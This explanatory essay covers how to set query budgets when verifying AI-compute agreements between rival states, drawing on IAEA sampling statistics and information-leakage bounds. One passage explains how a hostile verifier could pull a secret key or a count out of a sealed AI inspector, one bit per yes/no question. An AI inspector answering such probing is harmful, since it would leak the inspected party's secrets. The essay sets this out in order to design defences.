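# Query budgets for verifying agreements: how many checks to allow when each check can leak secrets

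## Why the number of checks has to be agreed

A query budget is a limit, fixed in advance, on how much one party to an agreement may ask of another to confirm that the other is keeping it. The limit may apply to questions, inspections or the amount of information the answers disclose over a stated period. Parties need such a limit when the facts that would show whether the agreement is being kept are secret. Suppose a manufacturer has promised a competitor not to make a certain product. If the competitor's engineers may walk through the plant every morning, they will soon know whether the manufacturer is keeping the promise, but they will also learn how the plant works. If they may visit only once a year, the manufacturer's methods are fairly safe, but it could break the promise between visits with little risk of being caught.

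The party being checked is the inspected party (called the "prover" in many technical papers), and the party checking whether it keeps its word is the verifier. Harack, Trager and colleagues note in *Verification for International AI Governance* that in an agreement between two states, each may play both parts at once. A state that demands a thousand inspections of its rival may then have to accept a thousand itself.

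### A hypothetical agreement on training runs

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies the problem to AI through an imagined agreement between the United States and China. Neither state may carry out a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) that uses more than a specified amount of computing on the chips the agreement covers, unless it has declared the run in advance and opened it to monitoring. The agreement doesn't limit what either state may build, but it gives each state warning of what the other is about to train.

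National law requires AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat run jointly by the two governments receives narrowly specified records or reports of chip use, compares them with chip inventories and other monitoring, and asks for access to a site when something does not match. The governments agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences are. Daley leaves out the other states that host chips and cloud services, though he says a real agreement would need them.

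He also leaves the form of the records open. Cankaya proposes a more specific form in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Devices on the network cables capture evidence of every job that the inspected party's machines run. The inspected party keeps the readable evidence, and the verifier receives only a cryptographic commitment to each item, a short string of characters that fixes the content without revealing it. Later the verifier demands a random selection of items, which the inspected party has to produce. If it has altered one, the string no longer matches. Cankaya asks for evidence this detailed, arguing that totals, such as the computing that went into one model, are too coarse to expose covert development. Below, a record is one item that the verifier can have examined, such as the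 log of one computing job, and a check is the examination of one record or one site.

The verifier in Daley's case wants to know whether any run crossed the threshold without a declaration. A cheater could hide such a run in two broad ways. It could use a cluster of chips that appears in no log. No number of checks on the log would find that run, so the verifier would have to rely on chip inventories, satellite pictures and intelligence. Or it could hide the run inside the log by splitting it into jobs that look like permitted work. Checks on records help only against the second method.

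The records also show much that a state may need to keep secret. The same cluster may serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. A monitor who looks at chip inventories, the connections between chips, their rate of use and the training job itself could learn how quickly a state can mobilise its computing, where the bottlenecks are, which facilities do national security work and how a leading laboratory organises its most valuable process. Daley adds that a series of innocuous reports may reveal the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and that the inspected party has to consider what a rival could later infer from stored data with better systems. Cankaya lists model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), code and training data as things a hostile verifier would try to steal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025)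 also includes personal details in AI datasets among the things to protect.

States have long worried that inspectors would engage in industrial espionage, according to a historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear plants, cited in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). The paper also quotes the agency's statement that it has handled a very large quantity of safeguards information since 1970 with no substantiated case of unauthorised disclosure and no complaint from a government about one. The agency has an obvious interest in saying so, and its count would miss any leak that nobody noticed. Still, this is decent evidence that strict handling rules can make inspection tolerable, at least where the inspectors work for an international body and not for the rival.

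Daley asks for filterability so that an AI agreement does not depend on inspectors behaving well. By this he means that the evidence that a state is complying should be separable, technically and institutionally, from everything else the monitoring picks up, and that the inspected party should be able to verify what the monitors collected, kept and passed on. In practice the technical body would have to specify what each mechanism can reveal beyond compliance, test how much leaks under repeated queries and in combination with other data, and limit how long anyone stores the results. Daley acknowledges that nobody has shown this to be possible against a determined state. The work he cites in its favour measured and reduced leakage in six bounded tasks, which are much more limited than verifying a treaty. A filter on the official channel also would not limit what a state's intelligence services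 work out from other sources.

### An inspector that returns only verdicts

One way to approach filterability is to replace human inspectors, who remember what they see, with computer code. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, points out that code can be written so that it neither retains nor transmits anything beyond what the job requires, and that both sides can read it before it runs. The code runs in an evaluation enclosure, a sealed computing environment in which a program examines secret records and from which only verdicts leave. Verdicts are answers from a short fixed list, such as "compliant" or "not compliant". Harack reports that OpenMined (a non-profit), the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated a related arrangement, in which the parties inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. He thinks the commercial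 technology behind such arrangements is good enough for ordinary company secrets, but probably not for state secrets if a power like the United States or China tried hard to break it.

Until recently such a program could check only things that could be defined exactly. A language model can also judge looser questions, such as whether software does what its owner claims. Rowstron (2026), in *Agentic Witnessing*, built an inspector of this kind. The model sits in an enclosure, where it examines the inspected party's files with a few simple tools and answers the verifier's questions. A fixed filter blocks every output except "true", "false", "unsure" and "error", and the verifier never learns the reasons. Rowstron tried the system on the published code of 21 computer science papers, treating the code as if it were private. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*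 (2025) describes a simpler method for AI systems already in use, in which one country writes a classifier, the other runs it on its own traffic, and only "permitted" or "not permitted" goes back.

A single "true" reveals little, but a verifier can learn a secret by asking repeatedly. Rowstron describes how a hostile verifier could ask whether the first bit of a secret key is 1, then the second, and so on. A 256-bit key would take 256 questions. The verifier can also find a number this way. Suppose a log lists 1,000 jobs and the verifier wants to know how many served a military customer. It can ask whether the number is more than 500 and, if not, whether it is more than 250. By halving the range each time, it can always find the exact number in ten questions.

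An enclosure should refuse questions unrelated to the agreement, but relevant questions leak secrets too. A verifier that asks every day whether a run above the threshold is in progress is asking exactly what Daley's agreement is about, and after a year it has a calendar of the other side's largest experiments. Model weights are in little danger because they are far too large to leak through one-word answers, but schedules, quantities and locations are small enough.

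So there has to be a limit, and someone has to set it. In Rowstron's system, the inspected party does. Before a session begins, it signs a ticket that specifies how many questions the verifier may ask (40, in his example), and the inspector in the enclosure keeps count. This is sensible when a company invites an auditor in, because an auditor who finds the allowance too small can decline to vouch for the company. It would not work between rival states, because a state with something to hide would allow only one question. The verifier can't set the limit either, for the reasons just given. If the parties leave it open, a state that refuses a query to protect a legitimate secret looks just like one that refuses it to hide a violation. If the agreement specifies the number, a refusal is a breach only when the query is within the budget.

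Engineers can inform the number of checks, but they cannot decide it. In 1963, Moscow offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban and Washington asked for seven. Daley reads both figures as political judgments about how much uncertainty a government should accept. He expects AI agreements to require the same kind of judgment, complicated by a cycle in which fear of espionage leads a state to restrict access, restricted access leaves doubt, and domestic opponents use the doubt to demand more intrusive monitoring, which revives the fear of espionage. A budget that both sides have tested and signed does not end this cycle, but it makes it harder for either side to reopen the question whenever it suits them.

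### Records examined, answers released, visits made

"Forty checks a year" could mean three different things, and a negotiator who confuses them will give away too much or get too little. In an invented example, a data centre's log for some period holds 1,000 records, one for each computing job. The inspected party has hidden an undeclared training run in the log, and 10 of the records are connected to it. The verifier does not know which 10, or whether there are any. Assume for now that a check on one of the 10 always exposes the violation, and that a check on one of the other 990 never produces a false alarm, meaning a verdict of violation when none took place. A real log would be far longer (Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of jobs a day), but 1,000 records keep the arithmetic simple. A check on one record drawn at random has a 1 in 100 chance of exposing the run.

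Here are four ways to inspect that log. The figures are illustrations.

| Arrangement | Records examined | Answers released | Visits made |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI inspector examines 50 records and gives a verdict on each | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| AI inspector examines the same 50 and gives one verdict on the whole sample | 50 | 1 | 0 |
| Verifier puts 5 questions, and the AI inspector reads the entire log for each | 1,000 | 5 | 0 |
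| Human inspectors travel to the data centre and read 50 records | 50 | No fixed number | 1 |

The first two arrangements are equally likely to catch the violation, since the inspector looks at the same 50 records. But the first releases fifty answers, and the second releases a single verdict on the whole sample. The chance of detection depends on how many records are examined, while the loss of secrets depends on how many answers are released. Rowstron's ticket already limits the two separately. In addition to the limit of 40 questions, it limits how many times the inspector may call on the inspected party's files for each question, to 50 in his example. A full session could therefore involve 2,000 such calls and still release only 40 answers.

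Most of what a visitor learns never passes through a list of permitted answers, so limiting answers does not contain it. Visits are still necessary with an AI inspector. In Cankaya's design, people have to inspect the cabling and monitoring devices on site, or the evidence that reaches the enclosure is of little use. AMC Insights (2026) proposes an AI treaty in which on-site inspection is a second layer, with routine visits to the most important facilities and further visits when an anomaly turns up or a member state asks. An agreement of that kind would need a figure for each of the three quantities.

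### Where AI agreements stood in November 2026

No agreement on AI with such a budget is publicly known to exist, and by late November 2026 neither Washington nor Beijing had announced negotiations on one. In September they agreed to something much looser, a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that these steps include no verification or enforcement and do not amount to arms control. The channel was still not operational in mid-November, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

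The two presidents then met in Shenzhen. On 20 November Donald Trump announced that he and Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported no details of their content, timing or application. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions that involve AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement, and TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The guardrails could eventually require inspections, but there is no public indication that they will.

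Researchers have gone further than governments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that has not been negotiated. Under it, the United States and China would each run its own verification effort, using declarations, monitoring data and inspection results, and staff who leaked information would face criminal penalties.

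Two obstacles could keep states from signing a draft like this. The first is that the equipment is not in place. Harack and colleagues judge that states cannot yet verify rules on data centre computing, though they could within about five years of serious effort. The second is motive. Daley's agreement appeals only to states that value warning more than surprise, and a state that expects a lasting lead from AI has little reason to join. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian found that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large an American lead would have to be to allow a slowdown. If that uncertainty is widespread, an agreement may be some way off. Technical work can start earlier, as it did for the nuclear test ban. By Daley's account, a group of scientific experts spent two decades working on methods that the treaty later adopted.

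### The order of the work

Someone who has to set a query budget, or to judge one that a draft already contains, can take the task in this order:

1. Decide how large a violation the checks must catch and with what detection probability, meaning the chance of finding at least one sign of it if it has taken place. Work out how many records that requires.
2. Work out the leakage, which is what the verifier learns beyond whether the other side kept the agreement. Its unit is the bit, the information in one answer to an evenly balanced yes/no question.
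3. Weigh the deterrent effect of more checks against the secrets they cost, and choose a number.
4. Look for designs that reach the same detection probability with fewer answers.
5. Decide how to spend the budget over the period, so that the inspected party cannot tell when it is safe to cheat.
6. Compare the result with the quotas, the fixed numbers of inspections, that earlier treaties contain.
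7. Divide the budget among the verifiers and the sites.

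## How many checks a detection goal requires

Nuclear inspectors at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have been turning political aims into numbers of checks since the 1970s, and most of their method carries over to a log of computing jobs. The IAEA's standard agreement with members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty gives the aim as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", where diversion means taking material out of peaceful use. To apply that aim to 360 containers of plutonium powder, an inspector needs to know how much plutonium is significant, how many weeks count as timely, and how many containers to open.

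### Four numbers from one phrase

The agreement defines none of these terms. According to Cochran (2005), *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the job of defining them went to the Standing Advisory Group on Safeguards Implementation, a panel of outside consultants. The IAEA explained in its *Bulletin* that it also wanted the panel's help in deciding how to evaluate its own inspection reports. After several years the group had identified four quantities that needed values: the amount of material that matters, the time allowed for finding its loss, the probability of finding it, and the probability of a false alarm. In 1977 it sent estimates to the agency's director of safeguards as provisional guidelines for planning and evaluating inspections, not as requirements, and the agency accepted them on those terms. *Studies of Technical Criteria for the Application of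 IAEA Safeguards* (Shea, Tolchenkov and Hough, 1978) describes how agency staff were still developing technical criteria a year later.

The guidelines now appear in the agency's *Safeguards Glossary*. In the 2022 edition, the IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material with which it cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium, 25 kg of the isotope uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kg of uranium-235 for other uranium. These figures allow for manufacturing losses, so they differ from the critical mass, the least material that sustains a chain reaction.

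The time limit depends on how long a state would need to turn the material into finished bomb parts. The agency estimates that this takes 7 to 10 days from plutonium metal, one to three weeks from pure compounds such as plutonium oxide, one to three months from spent reactor fuel, and three to twelve months from low-enriched uranium. In the older edition of the glossary that Cochran quotes, the detection goals are one month for unirradiated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

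The IAEA commonly sets the detection probability at 90% (high), 50% (medium) or 20% (low). It adds that an inspection may achieve less than the chosen level if the instruments miss things. Inspectors fix the false-alarm probability before they run their tests, generally at a small value such as 1%, so that they don't have to investigate many meaningless discrepancies.

A 90% detection probability means that if a violation of the assumed size took place, the sample would contain a sign of it nine times out of ten. How confident a verifier should be after a clean sample also depends on how suspicious it was beforehand. If it began with a 1 in 10 suspicion that the other side was cheating, a clean sample at the 90% level should lower this to about 1 in 90, while one at the 20% level would lower it only to about 1 in 12. The 20% level makes sense for the IAEA where it already has other grounds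 for confidence. The agency may do less checking at some facilities once it has concluded, from all its information about a state, that the state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. Two rivals that have just signed an AI agreement would have no such record to rely on.

At least on the American side, little formal analysis went into these criteria. A document from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describes a cable in which Washington proposed quantities, detection probabilities and false-alarm rates to its partners before talks in Europe. The proposals came mainly from the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, and nobody had done a formal study to arrive at them or rigorously checked that they were consistent with one another. The cable was one government's proposal, not the advisory group's decision.

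Cochran disputes the values themselves. An earlier report by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, had argued that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about one-eighth as large. By the council's estimates, a technically advanced state could get a one-kiloton explosion from 1 kg of plutonium. Cochran also finds the one-month goal puzzling. If a state needs 7 to 10 days to make bomb parts from metal, an agency that notices the loss after a month is about three weeks late. He argues that even prompt detection would leave too little time to stop the state through diplomacy. Limited resources and resistance from member states also keep the agency's inspections less frequent than the goals imply.

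Outsiders also have trouble telling whether the agency meets its goals. The think tank FDD (2017) complained that the IAEA's annual report no longer gave results for the minimum quantity and timeliness goals that its guidelines still required. An AI agreement could easily avoid that problem by requiring the verifier to tell both parties how many checks it planned and how many it completed.

### The sampling formula

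Let N be the number of records in a log and D the number of bad ones, meaning records that would expose the violation. The verifier draws n records at random. It accepts a chance β (beta) of missing every bad record, so a detection probability of 90% corresponds to β = 0.1.

Take one bad record. The sample covers a share n/N of the log, so this record escapes with probability 1 − n/N. The violation goes unnoticed only if all D bad records escape, and the probability of that is roughly (1 − n/N) multiplied by itself D times, or (1 − n/N)^D. Setting this equal to β and solving for n gives

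n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

rounded up to a whole number. This is the basic formula in the agency's glossary, and the IAEA (1982) sets out the mathematics behind it in a technical manual on statistics.

The formula is approximate because the escapes are not quite independent. If one bad record has escaped, the n sampled records all lie among the other N − 1, so the next bad record is slightly more likely to be in the sample. The exact probability of missing every bad record is (1 − n/N) × (1 − n/(N−1)) × (1 − n/(N−2)) and so on for D factors. Each factor is a little smaller than the one before, so the simple formula tends to give more checks than needed. Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019) note in *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* that the excess is never more than three items. Where D is a large part of the log, the manual recommends a closer approximation,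 n = ½(1 − β^(1/D))(2N − D + 1). The sample never has to exceed N − D + 1 records, because a sample of that size must contain a bad record.

Inspectors do not know D in advance, so they use the smallest number of items a cheater would have to falsify, which is the significant quantity divided by the average amount in each item. In the manual's example, the store has 360 containers that hold 0.375 kg of plutonium each, so a state that wants the significant quantity of 8 kg has to empty at least 22 of them. For a detection probability of 95%, the IAEA calculates that an inspector should check 48 containers, about an eighth of the store. If the significant quantity were 1 kg, as the Natural Resources Defense Council's argument implies, the cheater would need to empty only three containers, and the same formula gives a sample of about 230, nearly two thirds of the store.

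Both calculations count a single bad item as detection. A more lenient rule, such as requiring two, would need a larger sample. But under the strict rule, the parties must also agree on what happens after one bad record is found. The IAEA draws up an additional sampling plan when its inspectors find a defect. An AI agreement would need to reserve some checks for the same purpose, or the verifier could find a suspicious record on its last permitted check and have no right to look further.

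### The log of 1,000 records

The next table shows how many checks the invented log needs at each of the IAEA's three levels, for its 10 bad records and for other numbers of bad records. The figures are illustrative, calculated from the formula, still on the assumption that a check on a bad record always exposes it.

| Bad records in the log | 90% detection | 50% detection | 20% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
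| 1 | 900 | 500 | 200 |
| 2 | 684 | 293 | 106 |
| 5 | 370 | 130 | 44 |
| 10 | 206 | 67 | 23 |
| 100 | 23 | 7 | 3 |

A verifier that wants a 90% chance of catching 10 bad records has to examine 205, about a fifth of the log. An AI inspector or a visiting team might examine 50 records, which would give it about a 40% chance of catching the violation. If the whole run were in a single record, that chance would fall to 5%.

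The assumed number of bad records affects the budget more than the confidence level does, because it can vary over a wider range. Negotiators will probably argue over a few conventional confidence levels, and moving between 50% and 90% never changes the number of checks by much more than a factor of three. The number of bad records could be one or several hundred, depending on what the parties count as a violation and how the log divides up the work. The cheater also controls this number and will prefer a small one, while the verifier controls only the confidence level. In some comparisons in the table, though, the confidence level has the larger proportional effect. With 10 bad records, lowering it from 90% to 20% saves 183 checks and divides the sample by nine, while going from 10 bad records to one at the 90% level adds 694 checks and multiplies the sample by a little over four.

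The length of the log matters little by itself. At the 90% level, a log of a million records with 10,000 bad ones requires 231 checks, hardly more than a log of 1,000 with 10 bad ones, because 1% of the records are bad in both. A log of a million with only 10 bad records requires more than 205,000. Cankaya expects a full system to screen millions of jobs a day, and that volume is a serious obstacle only if a forbidden run could be hidden in a handful of jobs rather than having to take up a sizeable share of them.

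Records also differ in how much a cheater can hide in them. A cheater can hide far more in the log of a job that used ten thousand chips for a week than in the log of one that used eight chips for an hour. The IAEA deals with this by sorting items into groups of similar content, called strata, and applying the formula to each. In the manual's example of a uranium fuel plant, one stratum has 12,000 items of 20 kg each and another has 47,760 items of 5 kg each. The sample sizes are almost the same, 470 and 475, because a cheater would have to falsify four times as many of the smaller items to obtain the same amount of uranium.

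The IAEA shows that a cheater can't beat this plan by taking a little from each stratum. If the inspector chooses each sample as though the cheater would take the whole amount from that stratum, the overall chance of missing the diversion stays at or below β however the cheater divides it. In three trial divisions of 1,500 kg over seven strata, the chance of missing it was between 4.3% and 4.9%, against a design value of 5%. The manual also solves the problem as a game in which the cheater picks the best way to hide the diversion and the inspector picks the best reply, and the resulting samples are nearly identical. The same reasoning is relevant to spreading a sample over several sites.

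Detecting a hidden run sooner takes more checks. Suppose the log of 1,000 records covers three months and the run continues throughout. If the verifier only has to detect the run by the end of the three months, 206 checks give a 90% detection probability. To have the same probability every month, and so catch the run before most of the computing is done, the verifier has to sample each month's records separately. Each month has about 333 records, of which only about three are bad, so this takes 179 checks a month, or 537 over the quarter. An agreement that requires early warning could therefore need more than twice as many checks as one that only requires detection by the end.

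### Checks that miss

The calculations so far assume that checking a bad record always exposes the violation. The IAEA divides detection into the probability of selecting a bad item and the probability of recognising it as bad. If an inspector recognises a bad record only 80% of the time, and the misses are random, each bad record escapes with probability 1 − 0.8n/N. The required sample is the original one divided by 0.8, so it rises from 206 checks to about 258. With only 206 checks, the detection probability would be about 84%. When only one record is bad, dividing by 0.8 gives 1,125 checks, which is more than the log contains. Even checking every record would then catch the violation only 80% of the time.

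Examining each record twice is usually less efficient than examining more records once. If misses are random, a second look raises the chance of recognising a bad record from 80% to 96%. But looking twice at 206 records takes 412 examinations and gives a detection probability of about 89%, while looking once at 258 different records gives 90%. Second looks become worthwhile mainly when the verifier is running out of new records.

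Repeating a check doesn't help when the inspector has a systematic blind spot. The IAEA distinguishes random error, which averages out over repeated measurements, from systematic error, which stays the same each time, so repetition can't reduce it. A scale that always reads 1% too high will still do so on the hundredth weighing. An AI inspector that mistakes a training run for routine maintenance because of how the job files describe it will probably make the same mistake when it sees the files again. Rewording the question may change some of its random errors, but has little effect on a gap in what it knows to look for.

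The same 80% could instead be the chance that the inspector can see through the cheater's disguise at all, with a 20% chance that the inspector is fooled on every record. The detection probability is then 72% with 206 checks and only 80% with all 1,000, so no budget reaches 90%. The IAEA describes the same situation for measurements of nuclear material, where the sample-size calculation sometimes returns a negative number and the planner has to accept a lower detection probability.

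The agency estimates systematic errors by measuring standards, which are objects whose content it knows. Testers could do the same for an AI inspector by planting records of known violations among the test material and counting how many it recognises. This would measure only how well the inspector handles disguises the testers thought of. A second inspector, built by other people from a different model, could catch some of what the first misses, but two language models trained on similar text may well share blind spots. A negotiator who hears that an inspector is "80% accurate" should ask whether it misses one record in five at random or every instance of one kind of violation in five.

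The expected number of false alarms grows with the number of checks. If the inspector wrongly flags 1% of innocent records, 206 checks on a fully compliant log will produce about two false alarms on average, and at least one 87% of the time. To keep the risk at 1% for the whole sample, the inspector could wrongly flag only about one innocent record in 20,000. The parties have to state whether a tolerated false-alarm rate applies to each check or to the entire inspection, because a per-check rate that looks strict may lead to an accusation in nearly every inspection.

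### Many small traces or a few large ones

A cheater can also choose how visible each bad record is. Spent reactor fuel is a well-studied example. Krieger and colleagues consider a storage pond with 2,500 fuel assemblies, each with 96 pins and 2 kg of plutonium. To obtain 8 kg, a state could remove all the pins from 4 assemblies or one pin from each of 384. A simple viewing device, which picks up the faint glow of spent fuel under water, detects tampering only if all of an assembly's pins are missing. A digital version detects it when at least 30% are missing. A scanner that measures gamma radiation can detect one missing pin, but it takes about seven minutes per assembly, while an experienced inspector with the viewing device takes three seconds.

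Checks with the viewing device cannot reveal the removal of single pins, no matter how many are made. An inspector who wants a 90% chance of detection against every strategy has to combine the instruments, using the viewing device on 172 assemblies, the digital one on 543 and the scanner on 379. By the paper's estimate, this takes an experienced inspector 53 hours of measuring, which Krieger and colleagues call unrealistic. Lowering the goal to 50% reduces the time to 17 hours. The agency's agreements also limit its routine inspection effort, so these hours are scarce.

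A cheater can make a similar choice with a computing log. Suppose the cheater can put the hidden run in 10 records that any competent inspector will recognise, or spread it over 100 records that look almost normal, each of which an inspector would recognise only 5% of the time. Detecting the first plan with 90% probability takes 206 checks, while detecting the second takes 456, even though there are ten times as many bad records to find. For nuclear material, IAEA experts calculate the detection probability for a range of strategies, from emptying a few items to leaving many slightly short, and report the lowest, according to *Statistical Analysis Of Convergence And Error Propagation In Stochastic Model* (Annadevula, Aghara and colleagues, 2021). A query budget for AI should also be judged by its lowest detection probability across the cheater's possible strategies. Otherwise the cheater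 will choose a subtle violation that the budget was not designed to catch.

### What simulations found about the assumptions

The standard calculation assumes that a cheater removes the same amount from every item it tampers with, that all items in a group hold the same amount of material, and that instrument errors follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Researchers at the IAEA and American institutions have tested these assumptions by simulating inspections. *Stochastic Approach to Inspection Evaluation* (Annadevula, Aghara et al., 2022) explains the procedure. The program draws a random sample from a population that contains tampered items, simulates measuring each one, and records whether the inspection succeeded. It repeats this many times and estimates the detection probability as the share of inspections that succeeded.

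Gazze, Aghara and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions Via Stochastic Simulation*, first confirmed that their program reproduced the agency's standard results. They then dropped the assumption of equal removals and found that the effectiveness of measurements designed to spot partly emptied items became considerably more complicated. They also replaced the bell curve with data from a handheld radiation detector, collected as they removed plates one at a time from research reactor fuel. Logistic curves fitted those data. The team describes its results as early and as a way to improve inspections, not as a refutation of the formula. Krieger and colleagues studied instruments that detect every defect above a certain size and none below it. They too found that unequal removals complicate the calculation, because when a cheater takes different amounts from different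 assemblies, even the order in which the inspector samples them affects the detection probability.

The assumption that all items hold the same amount seems the weakest one for AI. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* examines what happens when amounts vary and the operator obtains a significant quantity by emptying as few items as possible. An operator that picks the fullest containers needs to empty fewer than the average suggests, so the inspector needs a larger sample. Containers of one product in a fuel plant are fairly alike, whereas computing jobs can differ in size by a factor of thousands. If a verifier sets D from the average job, a cheater can hide the run in two or three of the largest, and 206 checks are then far too few to reach the 90% level. The verifier can reduce the problem by sorting jobs into narrow size bands or by examining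 all of the largest ones.

### What an AI agreement would have to supply itself

To use the formula, the parties to an AI agreement would have to settle on the smallest violation that matters. In Daley's imagined agreement, it would be an undeclared training run just above the threshold. D is then the threshold divided by the computing that an average record represents. If the threshold equals the computing in 10 average records, D is 10, as in the example. If the parties later halve the threshold, D falls to 5 and the 90% sample rises from 206 to 370. They may well have to lower it, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing, whereas the amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics, which doesn't change. A threshold that identifies dangerous runs in one year may miss them a few years later, so the agreement would need a procedure for revising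 the threshold and the number of checks together.

It would also need an equivalent of the conversion time. For plutonium, this is the time between taking the material and having bomb parts. For a training run, it might be the time between starting the run and having a usable model, plus however long the other side needs to respond. The IAEA's experience suggests setting the response time first. Cochran complained that the agency's time limits left no time for anyone to act on a discovery.

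The formula also requires a complete list to sample from. Nuclear facilities have to give the IAEA an itemised inventory of their material, with its type, quantity, form and location. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looks for AI counterparts to 24 of the agency's tools. For the inventory, she proposes a confidential report of all the hardware in a data centre, including chips, servers, memory, storage and networking equipment. She considers the idea sound but rates its present feasibility as low, because it depends on a central body with the power to make companies report. She rates a public database of news, publications and leaks about AI development as highly feasible, since independent researchers could build one without permission. It might point inspectors to an undeclared cluster, but it could not serve as the list they sample from.

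Without a complete list, the detection probability covers only cheating inside the log, not runs on unlogged chips. If a verifier considers the two equally likely, a sample with a 90% chance of catching cheating inside the log has a 45% chance of catching cheating overall. Checking the entire log would raise that to only 50%.

IAEA inspections used to concentrate on material that states had declared at declared facilities. Some states with comprehensive agreements turned out to have undeclared material and activities elsewhere. In 1993 the agency began a programme to check that declarations were complete as well as correct, which led in 1997 to a model protocol that gives inspectors wider access. Finding an undeclared plant remains difficult. Cochran quotes an estimate that a centrifuge plant able to make enough uranium for one weapon a year would cover about 500 square metres and draw less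 than 100 kilowatts. A cluster for a very large training run needs far more power and is easier to find, though this advantage shrinks if the parties set the threshold low.

One partial safeguard is to compare totals. The IAEA adds up what a plant received, shipped and still holds, and checks whether the material unaccounted for is more than measurement error can explain. A verifier with a reliable hardware inventory could similarly compare what the declared chips could have computed with the computation recorded in the log. Both methods are limited by uncertainty in the totals. Cochran puts the normal discrepancy at reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from spent fuel, at 0.5% to 1% of throughput. At a pilot plant that handles 80 tonnes of fuel a year, that is half to one significant quantity. In a data centre, the uncertainty would come from chips that the operator reports as idle,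 broken or under repair, and someone would have to verify those reports by means other than sampling the log.

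## How much the answers can reveal

If an AI inspector gives a separate verdict on each of the 206 records that the 90% goal requires, the verifier receives 206 answers from inside its rival's data centre. Before agreeing, the inspected party will want to know the most these answers could reveal, and a short formula gives that limit.

### The ceiling

Suppose the inspector has to choose every answer from a fixed list of A options, and the verifier may ask k questions. The verifier's plan then branches like a tree. The first answer leads down one of A branches, the second answer splits each of those into A more, and after k answers there are A^k places where the plan can end. The verifier wrote the plan itself, so the only thing it learns is which end it reached. Picking out one of M possibilities takes at most log2(M) bits, which is the number of times one has to halve M to get down to one.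 So the answers carry at most

log2(A^k) = k × log2(A) bits.

If the only options are "compliant" and "not compliant", each answer carries at most one bit, so 206 answers carry at most 206 bits. With four options, each answer can carry up to two bits.

This allows for a verifier that chooses each question based on the last answer, because the tree includes all of those choices. The verifier that counted the military jobs in ten questions by halving the range could have written all ten in advance, asking for each binary digit of the count. Nine yes/no questions would not be enough either way, because nine answers have only 512 combinations and the count could be anything from 0 to 1,000.

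The formula also means that the answers can multiply the verifier's chance of guessing a secret on the first try by at most A^k. If the verifier has a 1 in 1,000 chance of naming the site of a hidden facility, one yes/no answer can raise it to at most 1 in 500, while ten answers could make the guess certain.

The ceiling includes all the information in the answers, even whether the inspected party kept the agreement, which the verifier is entitled to know. Leakage can therefore never exceed the ceiling, and is usually lower.

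The same formula applies to cryptographic proofs. A zero-knowledge proof reveals only that a statement is true, but that is still an answer. *ZK-SR117* (2026) proposes that banks use such proofs to show that a lending model passes a supervisor's tests without handing over the model. Ten pass-or-fail tests every quarter reveal at most 40 bits a year. Correlation between the results can only reduce that amount, because forty pass-or-fail results have at most 2^40 combinations, however they are related. The paper is therefore mistaken in warning that someone who saw all the results together might extract more because they come from the same model and are correlated.

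### What honest answers usually carry

A verifier learns very little from an answer that everyone expected. Suppose, for illustration, that 99% of verdicts are "compliant". Each "compliant" verdict then carries about 0.0145 bits and each "not compliant" verdict about 6.64 bits, so the average is 0.99 × 0.0145 + 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.08 bits per verdict.

| Answers released | Ceiling with two options | Ceiling with four options | Average with two options, if 1% of verdicts are "not compliant" |
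|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 0.08 bits |
| 40 | 40 bits | 80 bits | 3 bits |
| 206 | 206 bits | 412 bits | 17 bits |
| 1,000 | 1,000 bits | 2,000 bits | 81 bits |

An inspected party would be unwise to rely on the last column unless it knows which questions are coming. A hostile verifier will word its questions so that both answers are equally likely, and each answer will then reveal a full bit. If the agreement fixes the question ("Does this record comply?") and a random draw picks the records, the verifier cannot do this. A compliant state would then give the same answer every time, revealing only that it was complying.

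That holds only if the inspector never raises a false alarm. Inspectors are more likely to misjudge unusual jobs than ordinary ones, and the unusual jobs may well be the secret ones. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a sample of 206 will produce about two false alarms, each of which will point the verifier to something odd in the log. The average of 0.08 bits per answer obscures this, because a few answers carry nearly all the information.

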